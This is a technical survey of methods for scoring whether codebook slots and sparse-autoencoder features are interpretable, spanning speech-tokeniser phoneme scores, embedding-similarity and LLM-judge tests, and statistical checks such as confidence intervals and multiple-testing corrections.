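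Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, use codebooks to summarise a language model's internal states and then measure mutual information between the slot numbers. They analyse this error and also note that the value can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes. For both reasons, they compare values only within one experiment.

The number of slots in use can greatly affect the score. *Multi-Rate Bandwidth Extension by Token Completion in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) measures how well the first codebooks of two audio compressors, DAC and SpectroStream, indicate which part of the frequency spectrum is active. After correction for bias, DAC scores 3.04 bits and SpectroStream 1.82. But DAC used 314 of its slots in this test, while SpectroStream used only 32 out of 1,024. As a percentage of the most information the used slots could carry, the scores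 are almost equal, at 37% and 36%.

### Speech, where every frame has a label

These scores are now tested mostly on speech. Given a recording and its transcript, an alignment program can work out when each phoneme (a basic speech sound) occurs, so every frame of audio gets a label automatically.

HuBERT is a speech model that learns by predicting the cluster numbers of hidden stretches of audio. The clusters come from k-means, an algorithm that assigns each frame to the nearest of K centres, so they work like the slots of a codebook. *HuBERT* introduced three scores for checking these clusters, and many later papers use them. Phone purity is the weighted average purity described above. Cluster purity is the recall of the slot that captures the largest share of each phoneme, averaged over phonemes and weighted by their frequency. The third score is normalised mutual information, called phone-normalised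 mutual information (PNMI) in the paper.

The table shows how the three scores change with the number of slots. The first two rows are from *HuBERT* and score clusters of MFCCs, a simple hand-designed description of sound. The other two are from *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (2023), which trains HuBERT further with a method called Spin.

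| Clusters | Slots | Phone purity | Cluster purity | PNMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 100 | 0.335 | 0.099 | 0.255 |
| MFCC | 500 | 0.356 | 0.031 | 0.287 |
| HuBERT with Spin | 256 | 0.641 | 0.150 | 0.655 |
| HuBERT with Spin | 2,048 | 0.654 | 0.151 | 0.666 |

With MFCCs, using five times as many slots raised phone purity slightly but cut cluster purity by two thirds, because each phoneme was spread over many more slots. In a separate test, *HuBERT* trained speech recognisers on such clusters. Going from 100 to 500 clusters raised PNMI from 0.243 to 0.276, but it also raised the word error rate from 17.86% to 18.40%. In the Spin rows, eight times as many slots barely changed any of the scores, so inflation from adding slots should be checked for rather than assumed. The quality of the vectors mattered far more than the number of slots. With 500 clusters, moving from MFCCs to a middle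 layer of HuBERT raised PNMI from 0.287 to 0.686.

A fair comparison needs a fixed number of slots. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in 12 languages, has two tracks. The first requires exactly 256 slots and allows several to stand for one phoneme. The second requires as many slots as there are phonemes, plus one for silence, and each slot must stand for a different sound. The second track is much harder. The best average error on the six test languages was 62 per 100 phonemes in the first track and 120 in the second. The error can exceed 100 because extra phonemes also count as errors.

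The model with the error of 62 had a PNMI of 0.64, so even slots that remove most of the uncertainty about the phoneme can produce a poor transcript. Most of this model's errors were insertions, where the slots indicate a phoneme that is not in the reference. PNMI treats each frame separately, so it can't detect that insertions have broken up a sequence.

Silence distorts the scores, as the label "other" does in the medical corpus, because it is frequent and easy to recognise. *Exploiting Cross-Lingual Knowledge in Unsupervised Acoustic Modeling for Low-Resource Languages* (2020) warns that silence biases purity, so it is worth computing the score again without the silent frames.

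### Speech tokenisers

Newer systems learn their codebooks while compressing speech, often so that a language model can process the result. Most use residual quantisation.

*SpeechTokenizer* (2023) trains its first codebook to match HuBERT's internal vectors. On the training set of TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences with phoneme labels, this codebook reached a PNMI of 0.71. The first codebook of EnCodec, a compressor trained only to reproduce sound, reached 0.28.

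The gap suggests that phoneme-like slots come mainly from a training signal that rewards them. *PAST* (Har-Tuv, Tal and Adi, 2025) reports more direct evidence from an experiment on its own tokeniser. With reconstruction alone, PNMI on the TIMIT test set was 0.35. Adding a small classifier trained to predict phonemes from the first codebook raised it to 0.71, and adding a second component trained to spell out the transcript raised it to 0.75. A high PNMI in such a model confirms that the training worked, but it is not evidence that slots come to stand for phonemes without that training signal.

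The same experiment shows that tokens with a higher PNMI can be much less useful for speech recognition. The version with only the phoneme classifier had a PNMI of 0.71, and a speech recogniser trained on its tokens got 43.0% of words wrong on clean recordings. The version with only the spelling task had a PNMI of 0.50 and an error rate of 15.2%. This may be partly because the recogniser used all eight codebooks, while PNMI was measured only on the first.

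*Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks* (Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet, 2026) reports the highest figure, but from the smallest sample. It studied the Mimi tokeniser on two TIMIT sentences, one read by 58 speakers and the other by 55. The PNMI of the first codebook was 0.84 for both. On average, 89% of a slot's hits had the same phoneme, and the label entropy within a slot was 0.31 bits for one sentence and 0.33 for the other. Each phoneme was spread over the equivalent of six equally common slots.

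These slots are probably less pure than they look. The two sentences have only 2,436 and 1,925 frames, so even shuffled slot numbers gave PNMIs of 0.22 and 0.29. Rescaling so that chance counts as 0 lowers the PNMI of 0.84 to about 0.79 and 0.77, which is still high. The entropy of 0.31 bits also seems to be an average that weights rare and common slots equally. If slots were weighted by how often they are used, the entropy could be as high as 0.74 bits, given a PNMI of 0.84 and about 25 phonemes. Saloev and colleagues compare 0.31 bits with a maximum of 11 bits, which is the limit for 2,048 slots, but the limit for 25 phonemes is 4.6 bits.

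The larger problem is that all the speakers read the same words, so a slot that responds only to the *s* of one particular word would score perfectly as an *s* slot. Saloev and colleagues provide a check by comparing which slots each phoneme used in the two sentences. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical use and 0.69 for no overlap. It averaged 0.61 over the 15 shared phonemes, compared with 0.14 when they mixed the two sentences at random. Some phonemes, including *s* and *g*, had no slots in common between the two sentences. The slots may therefore represent a sound in a particular context, as the paper interprets them, but two sentences are too few to show how general those contexts are.

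Alignment adds noise that can instead make a slot look less pure than it is. Each Mimi frame lasts 80 milliseconds, about as long as an average phoneme, so it often covers parts of two. The frame gets the label of the phoneme that fills more of it, and some slots may count as impure only because a single label can't describe a frame with two phonemes.

### Which codebook carries what

If the first codebook holds the phonemes, we would expect the later ones to hold something else. Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, tested this on SpeechTokenizer by estimating the mutual information between its successive codebooks and the content, speaker identity and pitch of speech.

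Content was strongest in the first codebook. Speaker identity was barely present there and was clearest around the fourth. Pitch had much less mutual information with the codebooks than content or speaker identity did. These estimates come from CLUB, a trained network that approximates an upper bound, so they are better for comparing codebooks than for measuring how much information each one contains. The content labels are 100 clusters of HuBERT's vectors, not phonemes. Since SpeechTokenizer learned its first codebook from HuBERT, a strong match between that codebook and these labels is partly a result of the training.

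The separation between codebooks was also incomplete. Sadok and colleagues found that slots in all of SpeechTokenizer's later codebooks were still associated with particular HuBERT clusters. In Mimi, the seven later codebooks had PNMI scores between 0.56 and 0.67. Saloev and colleagues take this as evidence that every codebook carries phonetic information. They may be right, but they report shuffled baselines only for the first codebook. If the later ones spread the same frames over more slots, chance would account for more of their scores. Khurana, Klement and colleagues (2025) used larger test sets and other tokenisers in *Factorized RVQ-GAN For Disentangled Speech Tokenization*. They found that the codebooks without phonetic or word-level training did not align with phonemes.

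Khurana and colleagues also looked for slots that detect words. Their tokeniser has one codebook trained towards phonemes, another towards the meaning of the text, and seven for the remaining acoustic detail. They computed F1 for each word-slot pair, which is low both for slots that fire on everything and for slots that catch a word only once. The codebook trained on meaning had by far the most slots with a high F1, the phonetic codebook had some, and the acoustic ones had almost none.

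A codebook can carry information about the labels even when its single slots score low. BigCodec, a compressor with one large codebook, had an average purity of 8% against the 100 HuBERT clusters. Sadok and colleagues then trained a network to predict the cluster from whole sequences of BigCodec's slot numbers, and it was right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for SpeechTokenizer. The information has to be read from combinations of slots, which none of the scores in this family measures.

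These scores also measure only what the labels describe. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) compared words that sound alike with words that mean the same, and found that four speech codecs preserve much more of the sound than of the meaning, even though developers often call the first codebook "semantic". *LM-SPT* (2025) likewise treats high mutual information with phonemes as a sign of local consistency, and uses whole utterances instead of phoneme labels to measure whether the content is preserved.

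### When a few slots take most of the inputs

Text rarely has a label at every position, but the words can serve as labels. *MemCode* first measured how evenly the system uses its 1,024 codebook slots, then used the words as labels to interpret the codebook.

Slot use is very uneven. Over ten long dialogues, the 10 most used slots took 39.23% of all assignments, and the top 100 took 91.53%. The system used 525 slots at least once, and 61 of them appeared in every dialogue. Slot 806 was the most frequent overall. The entropy of slot use within a dialogue averaged 6.00 bits, which is equivalent to using 2^6 = 64 slots equally often.

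To find out what the slots hold, the researchers looked for words with a high lift for the most frequently used slots. Slot 442 was linked to "prescription" and "medicine", slot 712 to accommodation and slot 715 to transport. In a plot of the slots against groups of words, the high values lie close to the diagonal, which the researchers interpret as a clean separation of meanings.

It is better to begin with frequent slots because a high lift in a frequent slot rests on many more observations. The 425 used slots outside the top 100 share about 3,100 assignments, or roughly seven each. If a word occurs once in all ten dialogues and happens to fall in a slot with seven assignments, its lift is over 5,000. In an average dialogue, the busiest slot receives 8% of the assignments, so its lift for any word can't exceed 12.5.

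But the paper gives no lift values or hit counts for slot 442, so the size and precision of the association are unknown. If "prescription" makes up 0.01% of the corpus and 1% of the slot's hits, the lift is 100, but the other 99% of the hits could be about anything. The diagonal pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because picking the words with the highest lift for each slot and listing slots and words in the same order tends to produce a diagonal even when most of each slot's content is mixed.

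Probing only the most frequent slots also leaves most of the codebook unexamined. If the labels held for the top 100, they would cover most assignments but fewer than a fifth of the slots in use. The rest could be specific and readable or leftovers that fit nowhere else, since either kind could be infrequent.

These rare slots may matter more for retrieval than their share of the assignments suggests. When MemCode searches its memory, it multiplies the score of each slot in the query by log((N + 1) / (n + 1)), where N is here the number of stored facts and n is the number that contain the slot. In a store of 591 facts, the average for a dialogue, a slot found in 294 facts gets a factor of 0.7 and a slot found in seven gets 4.3, so the rare slot gets about six times the weight if their scores are otherwise equal. To find out whether such slots are readable, one would have to draw some at random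 from the 525 in use, collect enough text to give each a few dozen hits, and report the precision of the best label alongside its lift.

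## How is a slot scored when there are no labels?

Without labels, researchers measure how alike a slot's retrieved inputs are. They either use a second network to compare the inputs numerically or ask a person or a language model to judge their similarity.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a single vector called its embedding. Similar inputs get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The embedding model should be frozen and separate from the network under study. Using the network's own encoder would be circular, because the assignment rule already groups inputs by that encoder's vectors.

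Suppose a slot has n retrieved inputs, with embeddings u₁ to uₙ scaled to length 1. One common score is the mean pairwise cosine:

c = Σ_{i≠j} uᵢ · uⱼ / (n(n − 1))

Eaton and colleagues used another score for their Crafter agent, the mean cosine between each embedding and the slot's average, m = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n. This score equals the length of m, written R. The cosine between uᵢ and m is uᵢ · m / R, and averaging this over all n inputs gives m · m / R = R² / R = R.

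R is closely related to c, because

R² = m · m = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · uⱼ

The n terms with i = j each equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) terms add up to n(n − 1)c. Hence

R² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c

The 1/n appears because every input is part of the average it is compared with. If the inputs have nothing in common and their embeddings are all at right angles to each other, c is 0 but R is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four inputs and 0.1 for a hundred.

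This effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose random pairs of inputs from a corpus have an average cosine of 0.2. Four random inputs would have an R of about 0.63. A slot with 100 inputs and a mean pairwise cosine of 0.35, well above random, would have an R of only 0.60.

The random baseline must therefore match the slot's size. A researcher can draw many random sets of n inputs, score each the same way, and see where the slot's score falls among theirs. If the slot's list has only one hit per document, the random sets should also have only one input per document.

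Solving the formula for c gives c = (nR² − 1) / (n − 1), which removes the effect of size on the average score and avoids comparing every pair. Size still affects how much the score varies by chance, since four inputs give only 6 pairs and a hundred give 4,950. A small slot can easily have a high c by chance, so this score still needs a baseline of the same size.

### The choice of embedding model

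Two pictures can be alike in subject, colour or composition, and the embedding model determines how much each kind of likeness counts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) includes figures that show how much the choice of embedding model can change a score.

They studied sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a large set. A feature resembles a slot, but it also has an activation, a strength that varies between inputs. Their monosemanticity score therefore weights each pair of images by the product of their activations:

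MS = Σ_{i≠j} aᵢaⱼ (uᵢ · uⱼ) / Σ_{i≠j} aᵢaⱼ

Here a is the activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the image collection. The paper gives the number of pairs as the denominator, but it also reports scores of 1.00. A feature that is inactive on most images could reach that score only if the sum were divided by the total weight.

For a codebook slot, a is 1 for inputs that select the slot and 0 for all others, so the score reduces to the mean pairwise cosine of the selected inputs. Weighting makes more sense for a memory table with gates, though it can hide weakly activating inputs that differ from the rest. If two inputs with activation 1 have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and a third with activation 0.1 has a cosine of 0 with both, the weighted score is 0.75, while the plain average over the three pairs is 0.30.

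Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They used two embedding models, DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, and a smaller version of CLIP. The neurons in CLIP's last layer averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with the smaller CLIP. These neurons respond at least slightly to almost every picture, so their scores are close to the average similarity of any two pictures and can serve as a random baseline. A raw score of 0.48 is therefore no better than chance with the smaller CLIP, though it would be high with DINOv2. The features of one sparse autoencoder on the same layer averaged 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with the smaller CLIP. On a scale where the neurons' average is 0 and identical pictures score 1, the features average 0.22 and 0.27.

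The best score in a large set of features is poor evidence about the rest. In the same study, making the autoencoder 16 times wider raised its best feature's score with DINOv2 from 0.89 to 1.00 but lowered the average from 0.23 to 0.13. Some features with a perfect score may respond to only two or three nearly identical pictures.

In a comparison of the score with human judgement, people saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons or features and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, each judged by three people, the majority chose the one with the higher score about 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, barely better than guessing, and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is therefore good at separating very focused features from very mixed ones. But because people saw only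 the strongest images, we don't know whether their judgements would match the score for all the images that activate a feature.

Text is harder, because a slot responds to one token while an embedding usually describes a whole passage. A slot that fires only on commas would be perfectly consistent, yet its passages could be about anything. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, embedded passages and tested whether each one was closer to passages that activate a given feature of a small language model than to passages that don't. Even the passages with the strongest activations scored only 0.64 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. They suspect that the embeddings mostly missed which token the feature was responding to.

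### Naming and detection

For the simplest judged score, a judge reads some of a slot's inputs, states their common theme and perhaps rates how clear it is. The judge can be told which token to look at. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses this method for sparse autoencoders. The language model GPT-4o reads the contexts that activate a feature most strongly, describes the feature, classifies what triggers it and scores it. The researchers checked these annotations against human ones and reported the average score of 100 features drawn at random from those that had passed an interpretability filter.

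A rating of this kind can't detect a name that is too broad, because the judge sees only inputs from the slot. For example, the name "outdoor photograph" would fit every picture in a slot that encodes water.

A detection test avoids this problem. The judge gets the name and a mix of unseen inputs, some from the slot and some distractors from elsewhere, and decides which ones fit the name. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI established a more expensive version in 2023, in which GPT-4 used a description to predict a unit's activation token by token. In 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI introduced detection for sparse autoencoders. Their judge only has to decide whether a passage activates the feature, which, together with the use of open models, cut the cost about 150-fold.

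Suppose a judge uses the name "water" to classify 20 inputs from slot 17 and 20 distractors. It accepts 16 of the slot's inputs and rejects 18 of the distractors. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two success rates, (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, where guessing would give 0.50.

A name that fits 80% of a slot's inputs and 10% of other inputs may still be a poor guide to the slot. If slot 17 is used at one position in a thousand, a million positions contain 1,000 of its inputs, and the name "water" fits about 800 of them. The name also fits 10% of the other 999,000, or about 99,900. Fewer than 1% of the inputs that fit the name would then belong to slot 17. The rest could belong to other water slots, or the name could be too general. Distractors from slots with nearby vectors make the test harder and show whether the name separates slot 17 from its neighbours.

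### Finding the intruder

An intruder test can score a slot without a name for what the slot encodes. A judge sees several of the slot's inputs and one input from elsewhere, and has to find the one that doesn't belong. Paulo and Belrose trace the idea to Chang and colleagues, who in 2009 tested topic models, programs that group words that tend to occur together. Participants saw words from one topic mixed with an unrelated word. If they couldn't spot the unrelated word, the topic probably didn't make sense to them.

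Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to sparse autoencoders. Each question shows four passages of 32 tokens that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, so guessing is right 20% of the time. They highlight the activating tokens in the four passages and about as many random tokens in the intruder. The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations can be tested separately.

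The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. People can evidently recognise what many features respond to without putting it into words.

A slot can score well even if it has two meanings. Suppose a slot receives water and grass equally often, and the intruder shows a road. Four random members will all show the same content with probability 1/8, split two and two with probability 3/8, and split three and one with probability 1/2. In the first two cases, a careful judge can find the road because it is the only picture without a match. In the third, the judge has to guess between the road and the lone member. The expected accuracy is therefore 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4 = 75%, well above the 65% average for the sparse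 autoencoder features. To rule out a slot with two meanings, a researcher has to read the questions that the judge got wrong or compare members in pairs.

### How reliable are judges?

Language models can agree well with people on the intruder test. Across the 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, though people tended to do slightly better. The choice of judge matters, however, because Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27% of the time and would make almost any slot look meaningless.

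Other tests agreed less with the human intruder scores than a language model taking the intruder test did. The ordinary correlation coefficient was 0.84 for the model's intruder scores, 0.69 for fuzzing (in which the judge decides whether highlighted tokens fit a name), 0.50 for detection and 0.48 for embeddings. This comparison favours the intruder test because people and models were doing the same task. Still, a detection score can be low because the name is bad, even when the feature is coherent.

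High scores can also result from how the software builds the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small. The software had cut each activating passage around the token with the strongest activation, so that token was exactly in the middle in 91.3% of them. A rule that doesn't use the feature's name and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges, which read the name.

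The stored tests don't record which tokens were highlighted, so Chen reconstructed the highlighting from the software's code. With random highlighting in the non-activating passages, the rule would still score 0.880.

The judges don't seem to have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed the rule in the few cases (16 for each judge) where it disagreed with the right answer. But when ignoring the name gives a better score than reading it, the score can't show whether the name is good. Chen recommends reporting the best score that such rules achieve on the same items and repeating the test with names swapped between features. The names clearly mattered on passages cut at random places, where one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right names and 0.013 when it had the wrong ones.

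Codebooks make this shortcut easy to avoid. Every position in a passage selects a slot, so a distractor can have one position highlighted, in the same place as in the real members.

Chen also cites two related findings from 2026. Heap and colleagues found that the usual metrics give good scores to sparse autoencoders even when the underlying language model has random weights. Van der Ben and colleagues found that test settings, such as the corpus and the choice of examples, affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did. A judged score should therefore be compared with the score of another codebook under identical settings, and ideally with that of one built on an untrained network.

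### CLVQ-VAE, a codebook made for interpretation

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) used purity, judges, human readers and ablation to evaluate a codebook called CLVQ-VAE. It replaces each of a language model's vectors at one layer with one of 400 slots, and trains a decoder to predict the vectors four layers higher. The aim is to capture information that several layers share.

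The encoder changes the original vector only moderately, mixing in a transformed copy with a weight of at most one half. During training, the method samples from the five nearest slots, favoring closer ones, so that more slots stay in use. The decoder also receives the encoder's vectors from before the replacement, so the slots don't have to carry everything the prediction requires, and details may bypass them.

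The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, for each task and only prompted two larger ones, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative (ERASER-Movie), online comments as toxic or not (Jigsaw), and news items under one of four topics (AG News).

None of these datasets labels individual words, so each word inherits the label of its sentence. Average purity was between 0.60 and 0.76 on the two tasks with two labels, where the paper gives a random baseline of 0.50. On AG News it was between 0.35 and 0.47, against a baseline of 0.25. But chance purity is higher in small slots. In a five-word slot, the smallest the paper includes, it would be 0.69 if two labels were equally common. Words from the same sentence also share a label, which makes pure slots more likely. The true margin over chance is therefore smaller than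 the gap between these averages and the baselines, by an amount that can't be calculated from these figures.

The same word can go to different slots depending on the label of the text it appears in. In a negative review, "entertainment" went to slot 137, where 91% of the words came from negative reviews. In a positive one, it went to slot 73, where 97% came from positive reviews. Depending on the model and task, between 28% and 76% of the content words analysed had different preferred slots under different labels.

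So these slots encode more than the word itself. But the difference may have little to do with the meaning of "entertainment", since a model that detects that a review is negative could encode this in its representation of every word. Garg and colleagues compared pairs of sentences with similar wording and found that pairs with the same label shared more slots than pairs with different labels. The ratio was 2.1 to 7.6 for RoBERTa but only 1.05 to 1.55 for the other three models, so the strong separation in the paper's examples, which come from RoBERTa, isn't typical.

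Four language models rated, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), how well a slot's ten most frequent words supported the analyzed model's prediction. If the slot mainly held whole-sentence vectors, they rated sample sentences instead. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, compared with 1.82 for a version that rebuilds the same layer, 1.80 for a cross-layer sparse autoencoder and 1.68 for hierarchical clustering. In one-on-one comparisons between methods, CLVQ-VAE had the higher average rating 66.7% of the time, and the other three each did so 44.4% of the time. The abstract instead describes the 66.7% as the share of comparisons in which judges ranked CLVQ-VAE first.

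CLVQ-VAE's lead is small, and its average rating is below "fair". Agreement among the judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 for Jigsaw but only 0.23 for AG News. The judges also answered a different question from the one used in an intruder test. A slot with a jumble of complimentary words would support a positive prediction very well without having any narrower meaning.

In the human study, 14 people guessed the model's predictions for 19 film-review sentences from word clouds, without seeing the sentences. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering, where chance is about 50%. The model was wrong on some of the sentences, so people were recovering its prediction and not just the true sentiment. People mostly agreed with each other about CLVQ-VAE's word clouds, so the 266 guesses per method are weaker evidence than 266 independent guesses would be. The gap is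 roughly 15 versus 10 correct out of 19 sentences.

### What happened when the researchers removed a slot's direction

Garg and colleagues also tested whether the slots contain information that matters for the task. For each sentence, they found the word that contributed most to the model's prediction and looked up its slot. They then removed the direction of the slot's vector e from the sentence's vector x:

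x′ = x − (x · e / ‖e‖²) e

A small classifier trained on the unaltered vectors then predicted the label from x′. Lower accuracy indicates that the removed direction mattered more. The table compares CLVQ-VAE with whichever of the four other methods lowered accuracy most.

| Task | Model | Unaltered | CLVQ-VAE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 87.8% | 5.9% | 6.3% (single-layer codebook) |
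| Film reviews | BERT | 82.5% | 53.1% | 46.6% (cross-layer autoencoder) |
| Film reviews | LLaMA | 90.5% | 78.5% | 77.8% (clustering) |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 87.3% | 61.1% | 61.4% (single-layer codebook) |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 91.2% | 61.3% | 56.3% (clustering) |
| Toxic comments | BERT | 90.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% (clustering) |
| Toxic comments | LLaMA | 84.3% | 79.3% | 76.2% (single-layer codebook) |
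| Toxic comments | Qwen | 83.1% | 58.1% | 59.2% (single-layer codebook) |
| News topics | RoBERTa | 72.8% | 9.9% | 10.1% (single-layer codebook) |
| News topics | BERT | 74.6% | 64.9% | 26.6% (single-layer autoencoder) |
| News topics | LLaMA | 89.0% | 87.6% | 84.9% (clustering) |
| News topics | Qwen | 88.8% | 75.4% | 71.6% (single-layer codebook) |

CLVQ-VAE has the lowest accuracy in five of the twelve settings, more than any other method. Its accuracy is at most 2.1 percentage points below the next lowest in those five, and between 0.7 and 38.4 points above the lowest in the other seven. The sparse autoencoders had an advantage because the researchers removed ten of their directions but only one for a codebook. That doesn't explain the largest gap, because removing a single direction from the cross-layer autoencoder still brought BERT down to 30.7% on news topics, far below CLVQ-VAE's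 64.9%.

The paper's headline figure, a 93% drop in accuracy, comes from the fall to 5.9%. With two labels, erasing the sentiment should leave the classifier guessing, at around 50% accuracy. A classifier that is wrong 94% of the time is still receiving the sentiment, but the removal has moved the vectors to the wrong side of its decision boundary. The effect was still fairly specific, since removing the direction of another slot in use left 62.0% accuracy and removing a random direction left 81.9%. The assigned slot mattered more than other slots in eight of the nine settings where the researchers compared them.

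The judging and ablation results come from slightly different codebooks. The judged codebook was initialised by clustering vectors by direction, and the ablated one by clustering them by distance. In a direct comparison of the two, judges slightly preferred clustering by direction, but ablation usually lowered accuracy more with clustering by distance. The slots that judges find most coherent may therefore not be the ones that matter most for the task.

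### VQLC, a simpler codebook on one layer

VQLC, which Yu and colleagues first posted in February 2026, comes from largely the same researchers as CLVQ-VAE and also uses 400 slots and the same three tasks. It reconstructs the vectors of a single layer, normally the last. Unlike CLVQ-VAE's decoder, its decoder receives only the chosen slot vectors.

Some slots look very specific. On AG News, one of Qwen's slots contains names of baseball players, such as "Jeter" and "Ramirez", and another contains names of football clubs, such as "Everton" and "Arsenal". However, the researchers remove punctuation and common function words before showing these lists. A slot that mostly holds commas could look like a football slot if its few remaining words were club names. Each list should therefore come with the share of hits removed.

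Three language models ranked VQLC's explanations of individual predictions against those from K-means and hierarchical clustering. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings, hierarchical clustering in 3 and K-means in 1. The researchers shuffled the candidates because their order can affect the rankings. They also left out cases where no two models agreed, which makes the rankings look more certain than they were. The prompt templates for both VQLC and CLVQ-VAE include a method or configuration name beside each candidate, so the judging models may have been shown which method produced each explanation, unless the researchers disguised the names.

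In the ablation test, Yu and colleagues measured the change in the model's confidence instead of a classifier's accuracy, so the numbers are not comparable with CLVQ-VAE's. VQLC produced the largest change in 7 of the 12 settings, often by a narrow margin. For Qwen on toxic comments, for example, the change was 0.168, compared with 0.167 for hierarchical clustering. Its advantage in computational efficiency is clearer. With 500,000 tokens, VQLC used 2.5 gigabytes of memory and K-means used 17.5, while hierarchical clustering failed above 200,000 tokens.

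The judges' rankings and the ablation results differed most clearly for LLaMA. On all three tasks, removing VQLC's directions changed LLaMA's confidence more than removing either rival's, but the judges preferred a rival's explanations. On news topics, they gave K-means an average rank of 1.19 and VQLC 2.08, although removing the K-means directions changed confidence the least. The judges also agreed with each other least in this setting (0.30, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 elsewhere), so their preference there may not be reliable.

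## How can one tell whether a slot's meaning holds on new data?

Purity, detection scores and judges' ratings all describe the inputs that a researcher collected. In the medical corpus, 150 of slot A's 200 hits were medical, a precision of 0.75. Someone who labels the slot "medical" expects about the same precision on the next 200 hits. It may be lower because the first 200 included more medical hits than usual by chance, or because the next 200 come from a different kind of text.

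### How much a sample can mislead

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a count. For a proportion such as precision, the Wilson interval works well even with few hits. If p is the observed precision, n is the number of hits and z is 1.96 (for a 95% interval), its two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Precision is 0.75 whether 15 of 20 hits are medical or 150 of 200, but the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 in the first case and from 0.69 to 0.80 in the second. So 20 hits are too few to rule out a slot that is wrong almost half the time. A perfect score needs an interval too, because if all five of a rare slot's hits are medical, its true precision could still be as low as 0.57. Slot A's label is therefore the safer of the two.

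The formula assumes the hits are independent, but hits from the same document usually aren't. Suppose slot A's 200 hits come from 20 documents, ten from each, and every document is either entirely medical or not medical at all. The researcher then has only 20 independent observations, and the interval widens back to 0.53 to 0.89.

Real documents are usually less extreme. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of hits per document and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two hits from the same document. With ten hits per document and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 hits count as about 36 independent ones, and the interval is 0.59 to 0.86.

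Keeping one hit per document avoids the problem, but a rare slot may have too few hits to discard any. The researcher can instead resample whole documents, drawing as many as there are in the sample, at random and with replacement, then keeping all the hits in each and recalculating the precision. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zheng and colleagues did this for a benchmark in which 951 questions share 346 images, resampling the images rather than the questions.

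### Testing thousands of labels at once

COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, has labels for 80 kinds of object. Testing each kind against the 4,096 slots that Zheng and colleagues examined in Lngram v2 would require 327,680 tests. If no slot were related to any object, about 16,400 of these tests would still pass at the usual 5% level.

Two common corrections start by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real association. Holm's method compares the k-th p-value with 0.05 / (m − k + 1) and accepts results in order until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than 0.05k / m and accepts the first k results. It aims to keep the expected share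 of false findings among the accepted results below 5%, which is a weaker guarantee.

The choice between the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections can change which results count as significant. When Zheng and colleagues tested whether their memory improved a larger model on ten benchmarks, the third smallest p-value was 0.0088. This is above Holm's limit of 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625 but below the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.05 × 3 / 10 = 0.015, so the result is significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg.

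Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the sensible choice for a dictionary of slot labels, since readers can tolerate one wrong entry in twenty. Holm's method is safer for a claim about one striking slot found by searching the whole codebook.

Neither correction covers tests that nobody counted. A researcher who reads a slot's hits and tries six wordings of a label before finding one that fits has run six tests. It is better to choose the wording on one part of the data and test it on another.

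### Which associations replicated in Lngram v2

Zheng and colleagues did this on a large scale. Lngram v2 makes 128 parallel choices among 16 slots for each token, in each of the two layers they examined. Of 10,000 COCO images, they used 7,000 as a reference set to find associations between slots and concepts, and held out the other 3,000 for testing.

They used three criteria for counting a concept as present: the image's captions mention it, the object appears anywhere in the image, or the object appears in the local region of the image. They also controlled for the token's position and the source of the image. Without this control, a slot that occurs more often in the middle of the frame would seem to encode whatever photographers tend to put there.

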